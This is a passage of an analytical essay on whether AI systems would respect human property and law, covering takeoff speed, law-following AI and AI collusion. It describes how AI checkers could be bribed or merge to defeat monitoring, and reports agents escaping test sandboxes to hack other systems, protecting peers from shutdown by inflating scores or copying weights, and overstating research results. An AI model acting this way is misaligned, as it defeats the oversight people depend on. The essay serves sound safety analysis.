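The AI is ten times as fast at repairs as the human, but in the time each repair takes, it could write five reports. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the human three reports for each repair. In a ten-hour day, the human makes 20 repairs and receives 60 reports, six times as many as the human could have written alone. In the time the AI would have needed for those repairs, it can write 100 reports, so it keeps 40 after giving the human 60.

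Now suppose that the land and energy needed to feed and house the human for a day could instead run the AI for 1.2 hours, long enough to write 120 reports. No owner would sell that land and energy for less than 120 reports. The human earns 60 and couldn't bargain for more than 100, because above that price the AI would do the repairs itself. Both sides still gain from the trade, but the human doesn't earn enough to live on.

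Salib and Goldstein admit that comparative advantage fails in cases like this, where humans use the same scarce resource as AIs. An AI short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The two are more hopeful about AIs short of computer chips, because humans don't need chips to survive. Such an AI could pay humans well for their work with goods it could easily produce. But chips need electricity, and an AI that could make more chips would have less need for human workers and would benefit more from taking the energy humans use.

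A human who owned part of a power station could live well without working. If it brought in rent worth 200 reports a day, the human could cover the 120 needed to live and have 80 left over. Hanson expects people to live this way in the long run, so his argument doesn't depend on wages staying high. But the AI pays the 200 in rent and gains only 40 from the human's repairs, so losing the repairs wouldn't deter it from taking the station if it could do so without being punished.

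Hanson therefore expects people to be safe in the situation where Salib and Goldstein expect their own proposal to fail. They differ mainly because Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, partly because the first AGI might make millions of copies of itself with identical goals. Once AIs no longer needed people, a single player would have no use for property law, but many separate AIs would still need it, and Hanson relies on that need to protect human owners too. His retired humans are safe only if the AIs remain separate and none of them can get the others to agree to exclude humans from the law.

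### Is obeying the law a value?

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what the courts might do to him. Hanson, like Salib and Goldstein, is trying to make the world safe even if AIs are like him. Other legal scholars want AIs to obey the law even when nobody could punish them. That is a built-in value, though a much narrower one than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would need.

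In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They want such agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" as one of their basic drives, especially when the agents work for governments. Today, officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out a ruler's illegal order. A government staffed by AIs that obeyed every order would lose that safeguard. Fines and lawsuits wouldn't replace it, because states and their officials often have immunity.

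Under one proposal, the law would place duties directly on AIs without necessarily making them legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a precedent in Spain, where the law recognises certain entities that have no legal personality.

Outside enforcement and law-following training fail in different ways. Enforcement can work on an AI with any goals, but only if somebody is likely to catch it and strong enough to punish it. Training could restrain an AI that nobody was watching, but developers might teach it only to look law-abiding during tests. O'Keefe and colleagues see their proposal as complementing liability for people whose AIs cause harm. Training and enforcement would also support each other, since enforcers who care only about rewards might help lawbreakers who pay them.

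A reader of Hanson's original argument asked why developers who could make an AI value obedience wouldn't give it other good values too. The best answer is that law is easier to specify. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that law can guide an AI's behavior as well as identify misbehavior. Suppose you ask an AI to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, and the date turns out to be that of the Indianapolis 500 motor race, when a room costs $1,000. The AI could learn a lot from the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, about putting your interests first and working out what you meant. It could learn from criminal law not to blackmail the hotel's owner for a discount.

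Developers can train AIs on statutes, which state general rules, and on court decisions, which apply them to particular cases and give reasons. The decisions help with Yudkowsky's problem of the microscopic smiley faces, because courts spend much of their time on borderline cases. If people dislike a decision, a legislature can change the rule. Human values as a whole have no comparable texts and institutions. Boeglin adds that law made by a democracy has a better claim to public acceptance than a list of values chosen by a company.

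Law is still far from a complete specification. Lawmakers wrote it for humans and took human limits for granted. Suppose an AI invents a way to copy a dying patient's mind into a computer. Existing law might treat this as murder, a medical procedure or something unregulated, depending on the wording of rules written without it in mind. The AI could also obey every law while steering people into changing the ones it found inconvenient.

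Strict obedience can cause trouble too. Legislators sometimes write very broad laws and leave the police to decide when to enforce them, so an AI that followed every law to the letter might refuse to do things that everyone accepts. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to follow a broad set of laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, which avoids some of the silliest results, but someone has to choose the set. Supporters make fairly modest claims for the idea. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology "plausibly desirable".

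These gaps may not matter much for stopping an AI from seizing power stations, because the law against theft is old and clear. Getting an AI to obey that law is harder. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether AI agents would break EU law in six areas while carrying out ordinary, harmless-looking requests. Larger models were not more law-abiding. Giving models the text of the relevant law helped, but some still broke it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also found that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of respecting copyright.

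Those tests involve much smaller offences than robbing a power station, and *EU-Agent-Bench* didn't cover multi-step tasks. But an agent that ignores a rule it has been shown doesn't have the drive that O'Keefe and colleagues want.

### Whom the law can punish now

In 2026, courts and regulators have taken action against AI companies. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked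 other systems.

The agents are not defendants and have no money to lose. A fine will change their behaviour only if it leads the company to retrain them or confine them better. Fining companies is a sensible way to govern AIs while companies can still do both. If an AI escaped its company's control, fining the company would no longer restrain it, and a court would need something to take from the AI. The property rights Salib and Goldstein propose would give the AI something to lose, provided the court was still strong enough to seize it.

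## How fast must progress be for one AI to escape every check?

Court seizures of property, boycotts and alliances against thieves can constrain an AI only while somebody is stronger than it. If one AI became a thousand times as capable as any other, it could openly take a power station and lose nothing. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one AI could get that far ahead before the others caught up.

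Whether one AI could escape every check depends on how much its abilities grow in the time rivals need to catch up. Fast progress alone isn't enough, because everyone might speed up together. If rivals copied each advance within hours, even a takeoff lasting weeks might leave many competing AIs. A takeoff lasting years could still produce a single winner if rivals were slow to copy it.

### Why one project might pull ahead

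*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the most detailed case for a local takeoff. It begins with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

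For AI, *k* stands for the return on thinking spent on improving thinking. If returns fall off quickly, even millions of brilliant AIs achieve little more than one would, which Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1, the first AI to reach that level improves itself very quickly by rewriting its software and buying or stealing more hardware.

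Self-improvement can easily stall. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* gave the example of a program that learns to speed up loops in computer code. It can speed up its own loops once, but then it has nothing left to improve. An intelligence explosion requires improvements that make later ones easier to find.

Yudkowsky's evidence that AIs could find them comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans doesn't seem to have taken vastly more natural selection than the step before it. People then invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use these inventions to make their brains bigger or faster. An AI could do that, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours. This is a good reason to expect steeper growth, but it doesn't establish how steep, which he presented as an open problem.

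Rapid growth must also stay within one AI project. Yudkowsky pointed out that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could import knowledge that already existed. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire human genes, so they fell further behind. An AI project would be in a similar position to early humans if its improvements didn't work in other people's AIs, or if it kept them secret. A lead of seven days might then grow until the leading AI could shut down its competitors or limit their growth.

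Fast growth gives inventors more reason to keep discoveries secret. An inventor can usually earn more by selling a discovery to everyone than by using it alone. But nobody would sell a discovery that could make its owner overwhelmingly powerful before a buyer could use it.

### Why it might not

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson still put the chance of a local takeover at "much less than one percent". He thinks technologies rarely advance in one big lump, improve almost every ability together, or, if they're powerful, stay secret inside one project for long, and a takeover would need an advance that does all three. He also doubts that owners closely monitoring a profitable AI would fail to notice its goals changing radically.

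If the three were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. They probably aren't independent, because the owners of a method that improved everything would have an unusually strong reason to hide it, and the faster it worked, the less time they would need to keep it secret.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, to eventually double every few months or faster, after a transition of roughly a decade. He still expects the growth to be shared, because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. He also rejects the idea of one "lumpy conceptual essence" of being better that a project could suddenly discover. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he describes recent AI systems as fairly close in ability and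 gradually improving.

Yudkowsky has conceded some points. By 2013, open-source chess programs were improving faster because programmers shared their advances. This and Hanson's arguments persuaded him that a world of many AIs was "not completely unthinkable". AI had also advanced a long way without rewriting itself, and in a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said he had overlooked "a more boring way" for AI to become powerful, which was to use far more computing power.

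He counted this against Hanson too, because AI had scaled up sooner than Hanson's arguments suggested. He also said he had never claimed that AI would reach human level through self-improvement, only that self-improvement could carry it far beyond that level. He still expected a sufficiently smart AI to "FOOM" if people lost control of it. Ngo replied that anyone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have become less confident that self-improvement was the important thing to understand. That seems right to me as forecasting, though it doesn't rule out a later explosion.

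Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how modern AI would be built. Hanson had more hope than Yudkowsky for Cyc, a project to build a vast database of logically connected facts, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* lists Yudkowsky's doubts about it among the predictions that are easy to score. But Yudkowsky also expected a well-designed mind to need little data, while today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, using hardware too large to fit in a basement.

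In 2016 Yudkowsky replied to the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Hanson won the debate. Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after an AI could pass an hour-long, "no-holds-barred" test of every human ability that conversation can reveal. Current models can do a great deal in an hour, but they still fail in ways that a determined examiner could find, so it isn't clear that the two years have begun.

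### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one always three months behind. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

| Ability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| Six months | 0.5 | 1.41 times |
| Month | 3 | 8 times |
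| Week | 13 | About 8,000 times |

If AI ability doubles every year, a leader who is three months ahead is like a firm with six engineers competing against a firm with five. With weekly doubling, the same lead makes the follower irrelevant. "Ability" here has to mean something that can be added up, such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day, because nobody knows how to measure intelligence itself that way.

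If the followers join forces and their abilities simply add together, ten of them can match the leader as long as ability takes at least about 27 days to double. With a hundred followers, that minimum doubling time falls to about 14 days, and with a thousand, to about 9. Having many rivals therefore helps a lot when growth is slow, but the benefit shrinks to very little as growth speeds up.

Growth may not be steady, however. Let A be ability and dA/dt the rate at which it rises, with time in years. Start the leader at A = 1 and compare three rules:

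- With diminishing returns, dA/dt = √A, so A = (1 + t/2)².
- With steady doubling, dA/dt = A, so A = e^t, which doubles about every eight months.
- With accelerating returns, dA/dt = A², so A = 1/(1 − t).

The follower's ability at any time is whatever the leader's was three months earlier. This is how many times as capable the leader is:

| Time since the start | Diminishing returns | Steady doubling | Accelerating returns |
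|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| 9 months | 1.21 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 4 days before the end of year one | 1.19 | 1.28 | About 24 |

Under accelerating returns, the leader's ability becomes infinite after exactly one year, when the follower's is only 4. In reality, shortages of chips or electricity would stop the growth before then. But there would be very little warning, because the leader is only twice as capable as the follower after nine months, and nearly all of the gap opens in the last few weeks. Under diminishing returns, the gap shrinks, and after ten years the leader is about 1.04 times as capable as the follower.

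Beren Millidge argues that for one AI to break away, its ability must double in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. He thinks this is unlikely but stresses that he is very uncertain. Training a new model now takes about three to six months, so a project three months ahead could finish at most one new generation before its rival reached the same point. Each equal improvement in language models also takes a larger increase in training resources than the last, which suggests diminishing returns. But an AI that could learn while it worked, or improve the software around it without retraining, might complete each round of improvement much faster.

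The calculation creates a difficulty for Hanson too. If the economy doubled every month and others still took three months to catch up, the leader would be eight times as capable as its rivals, even if no AI ever rewrote itself. To stay within a factor of two, rivals would have to catch up within one doubling time. So Hanson's argument requires ideas to spread faster as growth speeds up. They might, since copying software is much quicker than training people, but leading projects would also have more reason to keep their ideas secret.

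### Turning a lead into power

An AI that was eight times as good at research would still have to turn that ability into a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals caught up, and most ways of gaining power are slow. Elections come every few years. Millidge thinks earning enough money to buy up all the computing power, or to hire away rivals' staff, would probably take more than a few months. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare.

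Hacking is the fastest route he considers. The leading AI could break into rival companies and delete their models or quietly damage their training. Delaying them would be enough. If ability doubled every month, an attack that set every rival back six months would turn a three-month lead into nine months, and an eightfold advantage into a 512-fold one.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI would work out how to predict the shapes of proteins, order custom proteins from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction part in 2020. No takeoff followed, and the company later published the code so other biologists could use it. Designing a molecular factory is much harder than predicting a protein's shape, so this doesn't rule the scenario out. But one of the scenario's important steps came from a specialised tool that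 became widely available, which is closer to what Hanson or Drexler would have expected.

A close race makes a decisive advantage harder to win. Millidge points out that this gives anyone who thinks a singleton would be terrible a reason to race, even with no hope of winning, because a close second leaves the leader less time to take over. But racing also reduces the time every project has for safety work.

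### How much AI research can AIs do?

Monthly or weekly doubling would probably require AIs to do most of the work of improving AI. Suppose AI ability doubles every year, and AIs then begin to do part of the research instantly while the rest takes as long as before. They would have to eliminate about 92% of the time that research takes to reach monthly doubling, and about 98% to reach weekly doubling. Even a small amount of work that still depended on people or slow experiments could prevent progress this fast.

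Companies report that AIs already do a lot of this work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026), Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague request. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of such work, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. The decisions people make could still take up much of the time, especially if they're the hard ones.

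*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AIs can invent a new training method. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

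GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still couldn't fully match it, so both coming up with ideas and carrying them out seem to be bottlenecks.

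Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it asked AI models to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no model found a fundamentally new method.

These results are evidence against an explosion already being under way. They are weaker evidence about how fast one could start, because each experiment covers a single narrow task and progress has been quick. They are also less reassuring than they look if AI advances mainly through thousands of small improvements, as Hanson himself holds. AIs are good at making these, so they could speed up progress enormously without ever having a big new idea.

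*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found experts divided over whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or level off. More data may not settle the disagreement, because people with different assumptions can read the same evidence differently. It may therefore be hard to spot an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

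### How far apart are the developers?

The best measurements compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, it put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, has found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

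*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by about four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the real lag.

The leading companies' models also perform similarly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, October 2026) lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi, and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

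All these figures leave out unreleased models. CSET notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so the real leader may be further ahead than any public ranking shows. In one case, the lead turned out to be small. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public partly because of its hacking ability, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI then publicly released a model that seemed only slightly worse at cyberattacks. This is a single case, and outsiders could compare the two models only because Anthropic had announced that Mythos existed.

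Kimi's 93-day lag is almost the same as the three-month lead in the calculation. If capability doubled every year, Kimi would be about 16% less capable than the leader, and plenty of projects would be strong enough to help restrain a rogue AI. If the leaders' own AIs cut the doubling time to a week, the same lag would leave the leader thousands of times more capable than Kimi. The gaps of 2026 are therefore good evidence that no developer has escaped its rivals so far, but rivals would protect people in a fast takeoff only if those gaps shrank as progress sped up.

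### What speed leaves open

A slow takeoff wouldn't prove Hanson right, because AIs might keep one another in check and still have no reason to protect people. If ability doubled every year, an AI with a three-month lead would be only about 19% more capable than its rival, but after ten years both would be roughly a thousand times as capable as when they started. Humans wouldn't keep up. Yudkowsky compares them to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment, because a human brain can't install an AI's improvements the way another AI can.

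Good values would also be useful in that world. Yudkowsky thought that if one in a million cooperating AIs were Friendly, humans might get a millionth of the universe, which he considered quite a lot. In a local takeoff, the same success rate would almost certainly leave humans with nothing.

A fast takeoff, on the other hand, would make an AI's values far more important but no easier to specify or build in, and probably harder. Checking that each change to an AI preserved its values would slow a careful project down, which Yudkowsky called a significant handicap against less careful competitors. He hoped that enough money, computing power and talent might give a careful project the lead it needed. With developers only a few months apart, a company that stopped for half a year to check its AI's values would probably lose its lead.

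## Would the AIs side with one another instead?

Even if no AI becomes far more powerful than the rest, people are safe only while the other AIs would rather stop an AI that steals from people than join it. Suppose one AI designs a control system for a power station, and another company's AI checks the design for sabotage. The designer hides a way to take over the station and offers the checker half of the electricity. If neither AI cares about people, the checker may gain more by approving the design than by reporting it.

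Yudkowsky expects something similar on a much larger scale. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the twenty cooperate with one another and leave humans out. He adds that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent, even when people try to play them off against each other.

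In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing this, the designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and the checker will approve them if it can verify the commitment. Humans can't join such a deal, because they can't reliably work out what a superintelligence's code will do.

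Yudkowsky also gives a version that relies less on decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its blueprint, and this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker would find the code and understand its purpose, but a human checker would miss it.

### Why would AIs with different goals agree?

The staple AI and the paperclip AI compete only for metal, so they are rivals but not complete enemies. Suppose each values getting the whole universe at 100, getting nothing at 0 and the reward for honest work at 1. If they plot together and agree to toss a coin for the universe afterwards, the plot is worth 50 times its chance of success to each of them. Both do better by plotting than by working honestly if that chance is above 2%.

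The example assumes that each AI wants as much as it can get. An AI with the kind of limited task Drexler describes would have no use for half a universe and might prefer the safe payment.

The plotters also need a reason to trust each other, since either could keep everything once the humans were out of the way. People would use a court to enforce their agreement, but AIs might not need one if they could inspect each other's code and be sure it was the code actually running.

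AIs might also merge. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, argues that AIs could coordinate far more easily than humans, for example by combining their goals and becoming one agent.

Two AIs could merge by building a third machine together, each watching the other, and installing a program they had both agreed on. Each would then hand over its resources and shut down. If one held its resources back, the program would make the machine act exactly as the honest AI would have acted in that case, so cheating would gain nothing. In principle, two AIs could use this method to enforce any agreement that gave each at least what it could guarantee itself by refusing.

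They would still have to agree on a division, and adding up their goals can go wrong. Suppose a merged AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, and a gram of metal makes one paperclip or one staple. It would make only paperclips, because each gram scores higher that way. The staple AI would never accept this, so they would need a rule that split the metal, or a coin toss weighted 60–40 to choose between the two goals. This makes bargaining harder but still possible.

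Dai's conclusion weakens Hanson's case for shared law. AIs that could merge wouldn't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so Dai thinks working to preserve human law for their use would probably be futile.

Dai also points out that if people can shut an AI down or change its goals, it can't easily merge with an AI that has no off switch, because those people would then have power over the merged machine. He sees this as a difficulty for safety research, since it puts safe AIs at a competitive disadvantage. It could equally protect people, because an AI they can still correct is an unreliable partner in a plot against them.

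### Doubts about merging

Hanson doesn't believe any of this. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he calls it quite implausible that AIs would merge to defeat checks and balances, but he does so in a parenthesis and gives no argument there. He does argue that competition already limits most of the harm people do to one another. Armies limit one another, and tenants can leave a bad landlord. AIs that took over these roles would have AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers.

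Hanson gives the example of an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do much more damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but Hanson notes that people have long experience with coups and usually manage to prevent them.

These examples mostly show that people can cope with one disloyal agent. A general planning a coup has to worry about the other generals, but this is much less of a safeguard if they have all joined the plot. Hanson's better point is that people build AIs, and each starts out working for a particular owner who wants it to do its job, rather than arriving as part of an invading army.

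There are also technical reasons to doubt that AIs could merge soon. Today's AIs don't store their goals as a formula that another AI could read, and those goals may not be as simple as "maximise staples". To merge, an AI would have to solve the value specification problem for itself, by extracting its own goals and writing them down accurately. It would also have to prove to its partner that it had told the truth about its code and data.

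*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* assumes that superintelligences would find a way to prove their claims to one another. They may, but there could still be a period when AIs are already extremely useful and can't yet do this. Nobody knows how long that period would last. Copies of one model might not need such proof to side with one another, because they can often guess that another copy wants what they want.

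The same article argues that AIs could cooperate against people without merging or reading any code. Two criminals who know each other well can give matching alibis in separate interviews because each can guess what the other will say. A third man they hardly know will contradict them, even if they have nothing against him. AIs that reason alike might similarly plot together without communicating.

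More ordinary advantages, such as faster communication, might be enough. Suppose people offer the checker at the power station a reward for exposing sabotage. Before they next speak to it, the checker may have exchanged thousands of messages with other AIs, which can find out about the reward and offer more. The article claims more generally that those who can negotiate with one another quickly tend to make deals at the expense of those who can't, however much they dislike each other.

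Parties who understand each other better than outsiders do often side with one another, but not always. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon, meet in case after case, and generally understand each other much better than their clients do. Most still don't conspire to rob their clients, because they would be punished and most wouldn't want to. Neither reason would restrain Yudkowsky's AIs if they were strong enough to get rid of everyone who might punish them.

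### When does collusion fail?

Drexler thinks people have accepted the case for collusion too easily. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which updates part of his 2019 report, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for completely selfish superintelligences. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it, and argues that developers have ordinary practical reasons to choose the disruptive ones.

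| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Practical reason to choose the disruptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of AIs** | Few | Many | Competing proposals give better answers |
| **Refusals** | The plot works if only some join | One refusal ruins it | Extra critics catch more mistakes |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposing and criticising are naturally opposed jobs |
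| **Communication** | Any AI can reach any other | A few limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | A fixed model with no memory of past jobs gives stable results |
| **Knowledge** | All know the situation, and know that the others know it | Each knows only part | Each AI gets only the information its task needs |

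To protect a power grid, for example, an operator could ask several different AIs for plans. Other AIs, which hadn't communicated with the planners, would review the plans for sabotage and advise the people choosing among them. A planner that hid sabotage in its plan would need every reviewer to stay quiet, without knowing which AIs would review it or what their goals were. It also couldn't punish a reviewer later for reporting it, because none of the AIs would remember the episode.

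The number of AIs and the chance that one refuses to take part matter most in combination. Suppose a plot succeeds only if every AI stays quiet, and the winners then share everything equally. Each AI thinks each of the others has a 95% chance of staying quiet, independently of the rest.

| Number of AIs | Chance that all the others stay quiet | Average value of joining the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 47.5% of everything |
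| 20 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |

An AI should report the plot if the reward is worth more than the figure in the last column. People would have to offer nearly half of everything they own if there were only two AIs, but less than a ten-thousandth would be enough if there were a hundred.

This protection disappears quickly if the assumptions change. If any eleven out of twenty AIs can carry out the plot, they will almost certainly find each other, and joining is worth close to 5% of everything. If AIs can verify one another's promises, as Yudkowsky expects, the 95% becomes 100%, and each of the hundred can count on 1% of everything, about 160 times what joining was worth before. So Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether people can keep AIs from trusting one another than about the incentives.

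Yudkowsky's side can reply that twenty minds much smarter than their keepers may well find a way to cooperate that the keepers never considered. They might work out that others like them exist and choose to cooperate without any contact. Drexler answers that AIs this clever would also work out that some of the others were critics with opposed goals, and that plotting was therefore risky.

He also points out that he claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion. To refute him, someone would have to show that every arrangement fails, and he has seen no explicit argument for this. He seems right about the logic, but an operator has to pick one arrangement and can't easily tell whether it prevents collusion, because successful collusion would look the same as honest agreement.

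Even a good arrangement might only work on AIs up to some level of ability, and somebody could later build stronger ones outside it. Drexler would therefore put the first superhuman advisers to work on defence. In simulated war games, some would look for ways to seize power while others looked for ways to stop them. He hopes this would leave the world secure enough that a badly behaved AI couldn't do much harm, whoever built it.

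### Who would keep an open economy like this?

Drexler wrote his list for AIs that answer questions for an operator who controls what they see and remember. In an agent economy, however, customers want agents that remember last month's work and can deal with any supplier. This lets AIs communicate freely and make repeated decisions, both of which Drexler lists as conditions that help collusion.

Most schemes for mutual checking also rely on reputation, which keeps agents honest only if they deal with each other repeatedly. But reputation works just as well for dishonest deals, because agents can learn which partners will keep their word when they collude. An operator could prevent this by erasing the agents' memories, but then they wouldn't recognize an agent that had cheated them before.

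It isn't obvious who would enforce Drexler's conditions. A developer could restrict what its own agents remember and whom they talk to, but customers might prefer a rival whose agents had no such limits. A power company could hire checkers from several developers, but that would protect only its own stations. These precautions might add little cost, but software teams often skip security measures that are well worth the money, and they would probably skip these too unless they were already worried about collusion. A government could require the conditions for a few dangerous jobs much more easily than for all trade between AIs.

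### Do today's agents collude?

The clearest evidence so far comes from a pricing experiment. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude. Over 300 rounds, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their notes to themselves suggest that they were partly trying to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed the prices substantially.

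Both sellers used the same model, and a market with two sellers is about as favourable to collusion as a market can be. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020), much simpler learning programs that didn't understand language colluded less as the number of sellers grew. With two sellers, the programs gained on average 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, compared with 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

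This supports Drexler's claim that collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows, but collusion declines fairly slowly as sellers are added. The programs also colluded without communicating. They only had to see one another's past prices and compete repeatedly. Keeping prices high is very different from attacking people, because it needs no secret plan and a seller that cuts its price loses very little.

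Other experiments test whether models protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave seven leading models tasks in which following instructions would get another model shut down. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, but they sometimes inflated its test scores, interfered with the shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. The researchers invented these situations, so the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work. It is also hard to tell whether the models were acting out of loyalty or imitating the many stories in which one robot saves another.

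Models can also report wrongdoing. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported apparent fraud to outsiders when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. But it was reporting humans. There is much less evidence about whether an AI would report another AI, which AIs would have to do to keep one another in check.

### The OpenAI incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

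These agents were in a very good position to collude by Drexler's conditions. They were similar, could talk to one another, dealt with each other for days, and shared the goal of doing better on the tests they were taking. The attack also didn't need all of them, since it went ahead without about 500 of the agents. Of Drexler's conditions, only their large number made collusion harder, and not by much, because another thousand copies add very little disagreement.

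These agents were copies, not a diverse economy, so the incident doesn't refute Drexler, who proposes AI critics with different histories and opposed goals. But it casts doubt on how easily people can maintain those conditions, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and they found a way to communicate anyway.

Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software and AI, argues that AIs don't help each other by default. He relies on a single line of one agent's reasoning, which begins "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit". The agent then considers whether the group might find something that would help it later. Goedecke takes this as ordinary bargaining. An agent that thought of the others' tasks as its own wouldn't have needed a reason to help. He adds that some agents suspected an impostor among them, as human plotters might.

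Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, describe mixed motives. Agents joined partly because they expected the group's work to be useful, which fits Goedecke's reading. But the investigators also found a general inclination to help "peers", and some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances, which is hard to explain as bargaining. One researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain parts of their training. That might explain the behavior, but the investigators didn't look into it.

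It would be better for people if Goedecke were right. A selfish AI will betray a plot for a large enough reward, and Drexler's whole approach depends on that. An AI that helps its peers even when it loses out is harder to bribe. But if this habit comes from training, developers may be able to limit it, for instance by teaching agents to help one another only with work that their users have approved.

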